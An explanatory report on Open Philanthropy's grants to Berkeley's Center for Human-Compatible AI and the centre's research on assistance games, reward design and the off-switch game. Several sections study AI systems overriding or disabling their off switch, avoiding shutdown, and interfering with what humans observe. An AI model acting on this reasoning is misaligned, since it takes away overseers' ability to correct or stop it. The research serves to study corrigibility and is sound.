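Some of the later money for CHAI went through a separate nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). In July 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $403,890 so that BERI could hire contractors and part-time employees to assist CHAI. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* explains that universities often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical, administrative and other support. BERI had already helped CHAI with web development and events, and it might later hire research engineers, software developers or illustrators.

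Suppose a doctoral student needs a software engineer for three months to make a set of experiments run faster. At a large university, the professor may first have to get a new post approved, fit it into the university's pay grades and advertise it, or else follow the purchasing rules to bring in a contractor. A university needs such rules because it has thousands of employees and must account for public money, but the student may have finished the project before the engineer arrives. A small nonprofit that already has grant money can sign a contract with the engineer directly and lend CHAI the engineer's time.

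In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended another $250,000 for BERI to hire machine learning research engineers for CHAI. Professors and students had persuaded its staff that the centre could make more progress with more engineering help. They stood to benefit, so their opinion is weak evidence of how much difference the engineers would make. CHAI had about two years of expenses in reserve around that time, counting grants that donors had promised but not yet paid, so the shortage was probably of engineers, or of money that CHAI could quickly spend on them.

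This arrangement has drawbacks. BERI needs its own managers, and part of the 2017 grant paid for its core staff. The jobs may also be less secure than university posts. In November 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended a further $705,000, which included two years of support for CHAI but only one year for the machine learning researchers BERI had hired, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)*, which reproduces the funder's description.

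In 2017 the staff thought it plausible that BERI could eventually help other academic groups, and it did. Open Philanthropy later recommended $59,400 to BERI for Dragan's own laboratory, $35,000 for an AI governance group at Oxford, and $30,000 over three years for the Algorithmic Alignment Group, led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of Russell's co-authors on the 2016 paper. These sums would hardly pay for one full-time engineer, but they could cover small, irregular expenses awkward to put through a university.

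### Later grants to CHAI

Open Philanthropy also continued to fund the university directly. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*, it recommended $200,000 over two years in November 2019, which CHAI planned to spend on research by graduate students and postdocs. A separate $17,000 grant went to the publicity firm Press Shop to promote Russell's book *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019. Open Philanthropy noted that the book examined the risks of advanced AI and proposed solutions. Major British and American newspapers reviewed it, but no public evidence connects any particular review to the grant.

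The large renewal came in January 2021 and was meant to let CHAI expand its research and student training. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* now lists it at $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.39 million a year. That was a little over twice the annual rate of the first grant, but about a third of the $7 million a year that Russell had said the centre could eventually spend.

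The listed amount for the renewal changed in April 2024, apparently upwards. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* put Open Philanthropy's total support for CHAI at just over $17.1 million as of June 2022. The three direct grants to Berkeley now total about $17.7 million, which suggests that Open Philanthropy added roughly $600,000 to the renewal.

After the renewal, Open Philanthropy supported BERI's work with CHAI again in February 2022 and later recommended $1,050,000 over two years for the centre's interns. The internship money covered research stipends, software and computing, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*.

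| Date | Recipient | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years | Launch of CHAI |
| July 2017 | BERI | $403,890 | Contractors, part-time employees and BERI's core staff |
| January 2019 | BERI | $250,000 | Machine learning research engineers |
| November 2019 | BERI | $705,000 over two years | Machine learning researchers and other support |
| November 2019 | UC Berkeley | $200,000 over two years | Graduate student and postdoc research |
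| Date unconfirmed | Press Shop | $17,000 | Publicity for *Human Compatible* |
| January 2021 | UC Berkeley | $11,955,246 over five years | Research and student training |
| February 2022 | BERI | Amount unconfirmed | Collaboration with CHAI |
| After February 2022 | BERI | $1,050,000 over two years | Interns |

Open Philanthropy's confirmed grants total about $20.1 million, 88% of which went directly to the university. Other donors from the same circles gave much less. According to the EA Forum, by June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given CHAI almost $780,000 and Effective Altruism Funds just over $120,000. Open Philanthropy gave about 95% of the money from these three sources, though the figures leave out CHAI's other donors.

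CHAI held its first government-funded workshop in October 2022, six years after the centre's launch. The National Science Foundation supported the three-day meeting on provably safe AI. In *CHAI Progress Report May 2022*, Russell (2023) still described the centre as relying on gifts from independent donors.

The five-year 2021 grant ended around January 2026, unless Berkeley received extra time to spend the money. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, does not appear to have announced a follow-up grant. It is unclear who now pays for most of CHAI's work, which may rely on unspent funds, other donors or an unannounced grant.

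## The Berkeley center's research idea: machines that are unsure what people want

Most AI systems pursue a fixed reward function that their designers chose. Russell's group at Berkeley proposed building machines that try to satisfy a person's preferences but start out unsure what those preferences are and have to learn about them from what the person does. The difference matters most for a machine capable enough to stop people from switching it off, because a machine that is certain of a wrong objective has no reason to accept correction.

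Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a graduate student, was the first author of the three main papers on this idea. He wrote all of them with Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan.

### The assistance game

Inverse reinforcement learning already offered a way to infer a reward function from behaviour. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) saw two problems with using it to build a helpful machine. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might adopt the inferred reward function as its own and try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the person's reward the robot's objective and treating the person's behaviour only as information about that reward. The second problem is harder to fix, because the method assumes that people act as if the robot were not there. Someone who makes coffee efficiently reveals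 little about where the spare beans are. A person who wanted help would explain and demonstrate, and a useful robot would ask questions.

The paper therefore describes the assistance game, in which a human and a robot play on the same side. It has seven parts:

- S, the set of possible states of the world.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the players take actions aᴴ and aᴿ.
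- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, describes what this particular human wants.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward that both players receive.
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probabilities of the possible starting states and values of θ.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The starting state and θ are drawn at random from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At each step the players see the state, choose their actions and observe each other's choice. The best pair of strategies maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the start. Because the players receive the same reward, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, even though the reward function has no term for teaching or learning.

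In the paper's main example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and at the start every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The human moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. The robot learns only that θ is below 0.5, so it acts on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own work is worth only 1, but the robot can take this as a sign that she is nearly indifferent. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own work is worth 0.02 less to her, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more. When both play as well as possible, she makes one of each whenever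 θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task, with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The robot estimated the whole reward function better, and performed better afterwards, when the demonstration involved visiting several good spots instead of going straight to the most rewarding one. The "human" was an algorithm, and the theory assumes that the two players can agree on their strategies in advance, which the researchers acknowledged real people and robots cannot do.

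*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives another reason for people to teach. Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that its owner drinks only tea or that she likes tea and coffee equally and picks at random. If she makes tea, the probability that she drinks only tea rises from 1/2 to only 2/3, even if she acts perfectly on her preferences. The paper proves that there is a limit of this kind on the robot's confidence when people act as if they were alone, and connects it with the danger that a machine will resist correction.

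A later version of the 2016 paper lists CHAI among its supporters, but Open Philanthropy's grant is more clearly connected to the two papers that followed.

### A written reward as evidence

Engineers usually write down a reward function with particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argued that a machine should treat that function as evidence about what the engineer wanted in those situations. It is much weaker evidence about what she would want in situations she did not think of.

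In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target. Her training map contains only dirt and grass, and she wants the robot to stay off the grass. In one version of the experiment, her reward function gives +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. She forgets that lava might exist. The test map is 5% lava, and a robot that follows her function literally may drive through it.

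The proposed remedy starts from an assumption about Alice: she is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour that she would really approve of on the training map. If w is what she truly wants and w′ is what she writes, then

P(w′ | w, training map) ∝ exp(β × the true value of the behaviour that w′ produces there).

The number β represents how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities on evidence, to assign a probability to each possible w. On a map without lava, a robot that avoids lava and one that is indifferent to it behave identically. Alice's function therefore provides a lot of evidence about the value of grass but none about the value of lava, so the robot should remain uncertain about lava.

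Uncertainty alone would not keep the robot out of the lava. If the robot considers lava equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, and it maximizes expected reward, it will use the average of 0 and treat lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible reward functions. A square of lava then counts as −10, and the robot goes around it.

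In the simulations, this cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. The method still helped when the robot had no lava detector and saw each square only as a list of 50 measurements. Both robots did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot had to find a reward based on the raw measurements that matched behaviour planned on the sorted squares, which made it harder to work out what it should be unsure about. In another test, similar to the example of the vacuum cleaner that tips out dust to collect it again, two sensors agreed during training but disagreed on the new map. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognized.

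The same caution would make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The researchers thought it would be better for the robot to ask the designer about unfamiliar things. They tested the method only on small grids with simple reward functions, and without human designers. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extended the method by letting designers write a separate reward for each environment, then combining those rewards as evidence about a single underlying goal. This reduced the designers' work and improved the results.

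*Inverse Reward Design* acknowledges support from CHAI, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and two US government sources, so only some of the credit for the paper belongs to the grant.

### The off switch

Almost any objective gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asked whether uncertainty about the objective could remove that reason. CHAI and Open Philanthropy supported this paper too, again alongside other funders.

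A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. U may be positive or negative, and the robot knows only how likely each value is. It has three options. It can bypass the off switch and act at once, which is worth E[U], the average value of U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

Without the human, the best the robot can do is max(E[U], 0), the larger of E[U] and 0. Now suppose that it waits, and that the human knows U and chooses rationally. She allows the action when U is positive, so the payoff is U. She presses the switch when U is negative, so the payoff is 0. The payoff is therefore max(U, 0) in every case, and waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The advantage of waiting is

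Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This advantage is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If the action has some chance of being good and some chance of being bad, the advantage is greater than zero, and the robot does best to leave the switch alone, even though nobody has programmed it to value obedience.

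For example, let U be +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring to a rational human is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is 4 more.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, so she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. If she errs a tenth of the time, deferring is worth 5, still more than the 2 from acting. At e = 0.4 the two are equal. If she errs more often than that, the robot serves her better by acting without deferring to her.

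The advantage also disappears as the robot becomes certain whether the action is good. In the table, the payoffs stay at +10 and −10, and only the probability that the action is good changes.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Advantage of deferring | Human error rate that removes the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
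| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

With these payoffs, deferring helps only if the human is wrong less often than the robot would be if it acted alone. A robot that is 99% sure should override a person who is wrong 2% of the time. A robot that is completely sure gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect human, and it should override anyone who might make a mistake.

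The paper's own model of human error is more realistic, with people making fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This model leads to the same conclusion, and the authors thought that overriding the human was sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any kind of uncertainty and any pattern of human irrationality, and found that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) considered several limits on human reasoning and again found that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

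Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that keeping the robot permanently unsure makes it less useful, though it might seem safest. A robot that ignores good evidence about what people want will choose badly, and the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from. Designers therefore have to get the amount of uncertainty right.

### A machine that has learned enough

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. "The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges this limitation in its conclusion. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide for itself. AI safety researchers call the general difficulty the problem of "fully updated deference". Once a machine has learned everything it can about someone's preferences, that person's instructions give it no new information about them.

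In the worked example, the robot could do better by blocking the switch. If the human errs a tenth of the time, deferring is worth 5. Blocking the switch and then finding out U exactly, perhaps by reading her old messages, would be worth the full 6, so the robot should do that whenever the research reduces that value by less than 1.

A defender of the idea can reply that this is harmless if the machine really has learned what the person wants, because by her own standards she would be better off if it carried on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that a machine could know her goals perfectly and still lack a fact that she has, such as that the bridge ahead has collapsed. But a machine that allows for this possibility again has a reason to listen to her, so the reply still holds. It fails when the machine is confident and wrong, which is when people most need an off switch.

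### Machines with a wrong model

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and can disobey any of them. If its model of the human is correct, a robot that infers her preferences does at least as well as one that always obeys. If she sometimes gives bad orders, it does better by sometimes disobeying. As it learns more about her preferences, it disobeys more often, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

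A wrong model can make this independence dangerous. Suppose a self-driving car's model of its passengers includes only their wish to save time and fuel. A passenger asks for the coast road, which is slower and uses more fuel, because she likes the view. No preferences in the model could explain her order, so the car treats it as a mistake. In the researchers' simulations, robots whose models lacked some of the things people cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant considerations erred towards obedience and still did well in the end, so designers do better to include too many considerations than too few.

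Milli and colleagues also proposed a test in which the robot obeys for a trial period and checks whether each order, taken alone, makes sense under its model. If many orders don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. With a trial of ten orders, the test improved the results of robots with incomplete models. The researchers concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

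Ryan Carey, whose research MIRI supported, thought these safeguards still assumed too much. Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey showed how a small programming error can make an assistance-game machine incorrigible.

In his example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. One machine in ten has a plus sign in its reward function where there should be a minus. A faulty machine calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it looks better than the safe one either way. The machine is uncertain, but nothing the human does can change its choice. In 5% of cases, the machine is faulty and the risky action is worth −50, which amounts to an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. That is more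 than the human can gain from the other 95%, so she would be better off without the machine.

An ordinary off switch does not help, because the faulty machine calculates that it should ignore the switch. Carey then supposed that programmers had forced the machine to obey a shutdown order. The human can then ask for the safe action and shut down any machine that disobeys, a strategy worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty machine will avoid the situations in which the switch works if it can. Rewarding machines for shutting down makes the healthy ones shut down too. A reward that exactly compensates the machine for shutting down fails if avoiding the switch brings even a tiny benefit.

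He also found a gap in the trial period that Milli and colleagues had proposed. A machine might be unable to distinguish between two actions, one of which is shutting down. It would record every order as the action it expected, pass with a perfect score, and then always perform the wrong action.

Carey's numbers show that such failures are possible, but not how common they would be. Still, an off switch is meant for emergencies when other safeguards have failed, so it should not depend on an error-free reward function. Carey recommended a small, separate shutdown mechanism, simple enough for engineers to verify, and a machine with no incentive to remove it. He thought such a machine could probably be described as an assistance game. His criticism therefore undermines the hope that uncertainty alone will keep a machine under control, but does not refute the framework. *AI Research Considerations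 for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, cites him for the point that the uncertainty must take the right form.

### Irrational people

All these models assume that behaviour reveals preferences, at least roughly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a machine could learn without assuming anything about how rational people are. They described a person as a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to work out both p and R.

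Any reward function can fit any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, the process that turns preferences into actions. For example, a man who pays for a gym membership and never goes might want to be fit but procrastinate. The facts fit equally well if he wanted to pay and stay at home, and did exactly that. He might also have no preferences and act from habit, or want the opposite of everything he does and fail every time. Watching him for longer does not help, because all these explanations can predict the same actions for the rest of his life.

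When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it, and found that choosing the simplest did not help. Absurd explanations, such as perfect rationality or no preferences, are among the simplest. The sensible explanation is also about as simple as its mirror image, in which the person has the opposite goals and pursues them in the opposite way. Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured that sensible explanations are more complicated than the absurd ones, and supported this with informal arguments.

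When someone presses the off switch, the robot can infer that an action is harmful only if it assumes that people press the switch for good reasons. If the human in the worked example always chose wrongly, a press would mean that the action was good. The robot cannot tell from the press alone whether she chooses well or always wrongly.

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote that this was "no reason for despair". People judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. A machine needs some of the same assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann called normative because observation alone cannot supply them. The Berkeley papers already made one such assumption, that people usually choose what is better for them. The theorem therefore does not rule out the agenda, but somebody has to choose the assumptions, and a bad choice will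 give the machine the kind of wrong model that worried Milli and Carey.

### When the machine knows things the human does not

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell and all at CHAI, dropped that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). They found that the robot may then do best to bypass the switch, even when the human is perfectly rational and both want exactly the same thing.

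Their example is about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The machine has code that works on only one version, again with equal probability, and only the machine knows which. The table gives the value of running the code. Not running it is worth 0.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
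|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the human has to decide without knowing which code it has. If she has version 1.0, the average payoff is −1, so she refuses, and if she has version 2.0, it is +2, so she agrees. The overall average is 1. The pair does better if the machine runs the older code without asking, which loses at most 1, and waits only when it has the newer code. The four possible results are 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 1.75. This is the best the pair can do, and to achieve it the machine must act without asking her half of the time.

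The obvious remedy is to let the machine tell her which code it has. She can then make the right decision every time, for an average payoff of 2, and the machine can always wait. Garber and colleagues proved that this works in general if the machine can communicate everything it has observed. Partial remedies are less reliable. In some games, giving the human more information or adding a limited channel for messages makes the machine defer less often, although the total payoff never falls. This is a serious difficulty for the original idea, because a very capable machine would probably know many things that it could not fully explain to a person.

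The machine may also have an incentive to affect what the human sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines interference as an action that leaves the human less informed about the world than another available action would. According to Garber and colleagues' summary, an assistant can have a reason to interfere even in an idealized game where it shares the human's goals. Both papers rely on simple theoretical models, and the off-switch paper assumes that there is a single decision and that consulting the human has no drawback. The papers show that shared goals do not guarantee openness or deference, but their models cannot be used to estimate how often real systems would misbehave.

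### Solving larger games

For years, assistance games were also very hard to solve. The 2016 method uses an imaginary coordinator who gives the human a plan with an action for every θ she might have. With five actions and ten possible values of θ, there are 5¹⁰, or almost 9.8 million, plans to compare. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced an algorithm that reduced the computation exponentially. Because the human has full information, the algorithm can work out her best response without listing every plan. It also allowed for people who are not perfectly rational. In the larger games it could solve, the human again taught, and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

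Even so, the games remained tiny. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work used around ten or fewer possible reward parameters and artificial goals such as collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* combined methods for solving large games with models of human behaviour and applied them to a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. No computer could store a separate probability for each goal, so an assistant in such a game has to approximate.

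A larger set of goals makes designers less likely to leave out the one a person actually has, which was the main danger in the simulations by Milli and colleagues. But it doesn't settle the disputes about rationality or private information, which concern what the game assumes about people. A faster algorithm can solve the game even if those assumptions are wrong.

### Comparison with the training of language models

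Developers of language models also try to learn what people want, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the steps. People rank several answers to the same question. Developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from the rankings.

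This partly resembles the Berkeley idea, because the objective comes from human judgements instead of a formula an engineer wrote. But the learning and the acting happen separately. The finished reward model typically gives each answer a single score, which training uses as the objective. In the off-switch game's terms, the score is like an estimate of E[U] with no record of how uncertain the estimate is. In an assistance game, the machine would keep learning about the objective while it worked and treat each correction as new evidence.

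*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open language model, shows how far removed people can be from the training process. Its developers collected no new human judgements for this stage. They took an existing reward model, added a penalty for long answers and trained their system to maximise the resulting score. When they used an unfiltered set of prompts, the system became noticeably worse at other tasks, especially coding, and no person was involved in the loop to object.

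Supporters of assistance games see this separation as a weakness. Garber and colleagues cite Shah and others, who argued in 2020 that a single system that both learns the goal and acts on it can ask useful questions and learn from teaching. They also cite Lang and others, who found that people who see only part of what a system does may reward it for hiding flaws in its output. But the Berkeley results on private information suggest that assistance games have a similar problem. The conventional method also has a large practical advantage, since developers can apply it to a language model without specifying a set of possible human goals or solving a game.

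Some Berkeley researchers have since tried to avoid inferring goals at all. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues, including Dragan and Sergey Levine, argued that both imitation and training on an inferred reward often produce assistants that finish tasks alone when they should leave important decisions to the user. Their assistant instead tries to increase the user's "empowerment", meaning the user's ability to bring about the changes they want. It learns from existing text and needs no human ratings. In a small study of 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 31% higher rate. The researchers' aim of building an assistant that leaves the person in charge, even though it does not know exactly what they want, was close to that of the 2016 papers.

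## What the Berkeley center produced

CHAI's researchers published 54 papers in the 18 months to December 2021 (Russell 2022, *CHAI Progress Report*), and students published another 32 in the year to April 2023 (Russell 2023, *Progress Report*). Many of these papers have little to do with assistance games, and some would probably have appeared without CHAI, because several of its professors already ran large laboratories. CHAI's publication lists include a paper by Joseph Halpern on how computers in a network can elect a leader, and general methods from Pieter Abbeel's group for improving reinforcement learning. Open Philanthropy's grants ran throughout this period, but Russell did not say which donor paid for which paper.

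### Opponents that make good players fail

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. *Adversarial Policies* (2020) examined whether an opponent that plays a game badly can still beat a policy that plays it well. Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student at CHAI, wrote the paper with Michael Dennis, Sergey Levine, Russell and others.

They started with players that had already learned simulated physical games, such as a humanoid that kicks a ball past a goalkeeper. They stopped the kicker from learning further and trained a new goalkeeper against it, rewarding the goalkeeper for winning. The new goalkeeper could only move its own body and could not alter the kicker's program or sensors. It dropped to the ground and moved in ways that looked random, and the kicker often failed to score even though the goalkeeper had not learned to save shots.

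The kicker had trained against goalkeepers that stood up and defended, so it had never needed a sensible response to one writhing on the floor. Tests against ordinary opponents would miss this weakness. Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, hoped the result would lead researchers to pay more attention to worst-case performance, as control engineers had long done.

In 2023 Gleave, Tony Wang and colleagues showed that players better trained than those in simulated football can have such a weakness too, by attacking programs that play the board game Go better than any human. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The attacker let the program build a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring, and the program did not defend it until it was too late. Russell called this a "silly strategy that no human would fall for". People could use it too, and in February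 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that a human had beaten a Go program.

The obvious defence is to train the program on many examples of the trick. Researchers, including some at Gleave's new organisation, FAR.AI, later tried this and other defences. Some of the defences blocked the original attack, but newly trained attackers could still win.

Open Philanthropy did not list robustness among its four topics in 2016, so this work departs from the original plan, but it still matters to that plan. A machine that learns what people want may store what it learns in a neural network. A second system that searches for actions the network scores highly is then in much the same position as the attacker in Go. If the network has a similar blind spot, the search may find it, and the machine will then do something nobody wanted.

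### Machines that work with people

The first papers on assistance games used algorithms in place of humans. Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah and colleagues, including Tom Griffiths, Abbeel and Anca Dragan, tested agents with real people in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). They used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and make and deliver soup for points.

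Developers often train agents to play games by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. This works well in a game such as chess, where an opponent's unexpected mistake only helps the agent, but in a cooperative game a partner's unexpected move can ruin the agent's plan. Suppose two copies have learned to always pass each other on the right in a narrow corridor. A person who steps to the left will block the agent, which may not have learned how to get past.

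Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing together, trained a model to imitate them, and then trained an agent to cooperate with that model. When paired with new people, this agent generally did better than one trained through self-play.

This follows from the 2016 interest in people's inconsistency and limited ability to calculate, but it tests only part of the Berkeley idea. Both cooks know that soup earns points, so the agent only has to predict what its partner will do, not work out what its partner wants. Russell concluded from this and related experiments that real people are more complicated than simple models allow, though he thought progress was possible.

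Shah and colleagues stayed closer to the original topic in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). A robot can learn about people's preferences without watching anyone, because people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. For example, a robot that finds wine glasses stacked in a pyramid on the floor of a flat can infer that somebody wants the pyramid there, even if its instructions mention only vacuuming. Somebody must have stacked the glasses, and the residents must have avoided walking through them, or the pyramid would have collapsed. The method also gives a reason for the rule of thumb that doing nothing is fairly safe.

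But the world is full of things nobody wanted. The same flat may have a damp wall that the residents hate but cannot afford to repair. To tell the wall from the pyramid, the robot needs to know what the residents were able to change, so it again has to separate people's preferences from their limitations. David Lindner, a CHAI intern, and Shah extended the method to more complex settings and published the result in 2021.

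Shah also helped organise the BASALT contests of 2021 and 2022, which used the video game *Minecraft*. One task was to build a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. A reward function for "scenic" is hard to write, so the organisers supplied none. Entrants could train their programs on recordings of people doing the tasks, and human judges compared the results. The contests addressed the first of the 2016 topics, value alignment, without requiring entrants to use an assistance game. They also gave researchers outside Berkeley a shared test.

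### More than one person, and people who change

An assistance game has one human with fixed preferences. CHAI's researchers also worked on how to weigh one person's interests against another's and whether values are stable over time, both of which were among the 2016 topics.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto-Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), by Nishant Desai, Andrew Critch and Russell, is about a machine that serves several people. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that, under certain assumptions, anyone who acts for a group should maximize a weighted sum of what its members want. The usual version gives each member a fixed weight and supposes that they all agree about the facts, but Desai and colleagues allowed them to disagree.

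Suppose Ann and Ben share a robot that can do one job on Saturday, and each values having their own job done at 1. Ann thinks the chance of rain is 80%, and Ben thinks it is 20%. If they toss a coin for the robot, each expects 0.5. They could instead agree that the robot will work for Ann if it rains and for Ben if it stays dry. Each then expects 0.8, so both prefer this agreement to the coin toss.

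The general rule multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to what happened. If Ann and Ben start with equal weights and it rains, Ann's share becomes 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%, and the robot does her job. Russell hoped that such agreements would make it easier for rival groups to share control of a powerful system instead of racing to build their own. But over many observations, someone who starts out badly informed loses nearly all influence over the machine, even though their interests matter as much as before.

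Russell acknowledged that the first version of the theory assumed stable preferences, and that a machine built on it might therefore freely change what people want. Systems that choose posts and videos on social media can already benefit from doing this. For example, if people who watch many political quarrels become angrier and click more, a system that maximizes clicks over a year can gain by first showing quarrels to a viewer who likes both quarrels and cookery, so that the viewer becomes angry.

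In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Dragan proposed estimating how a recommender system shifts its users' preferences and penalising the system for those shifts. Somebody still has to decide which shifts are bad, since a good recommendation can also give a person a lasting taste for something new. In 2022 CHAI hired Jonathan Stray, a computer scientist and former Associated Press editor, as a full-time senior scientist to work on the subject. This was a change of emphasis for a centre founded to deal with far more capable machines, although Russell had warned about misspecified objectives from the start.

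### Students, postdocs and interns

CHAI's *Our People* page lists 15 former doctoral students among its alumni. Three more appear elsewhere on that page or in Russell's 2023 report, for a total of at least 18. The table gives the latest position CHAI lists for each.

| Type of post | Number | Former doctoral students |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | 4 | Andrea Bajcsy (Carnegie Mellon), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford) |
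| Large AI company | 6 | Michael Dennis, Scott Emmons and Rohin Shah (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta) |
| Organisation focused on AI safety | 5 | Vael Gates and Adam Gleave (FAR.AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Lawrence Chan (METR), Daniel Filan (MATS) |
| Other | 3 | Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI), Thanard Kurutach (Cruise), Paria Rashidinejad (postdoc at Berkeley) |

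Some of these entries are old. General Motors, for example, stopped funding the robotaxi business of Cruise, its self-driving car company, in December 2024. Russell reported that six CHAI students had completed doctorates in the 18 months to December 2021, but the number was probably five. The destinations he gave for them include Oregon State University, where Karthika Mohan became a professor after a postdoc at CHAI, and CHAI (2021) also described her as a postdoc.

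Most of the first graduates' work would probably have happened without the centre. Sadigh started her doctorate in 2012, came to CHAI through a collaboration with Dragan and graduated in 2017. Hadfield-Menell started in 2013 and had already written the first assistance-game paper when the centre opened. Fisac became interested in human-compatible AI through a course that Russell and Dragan taught on it in spring 2016, a few months before the grant.

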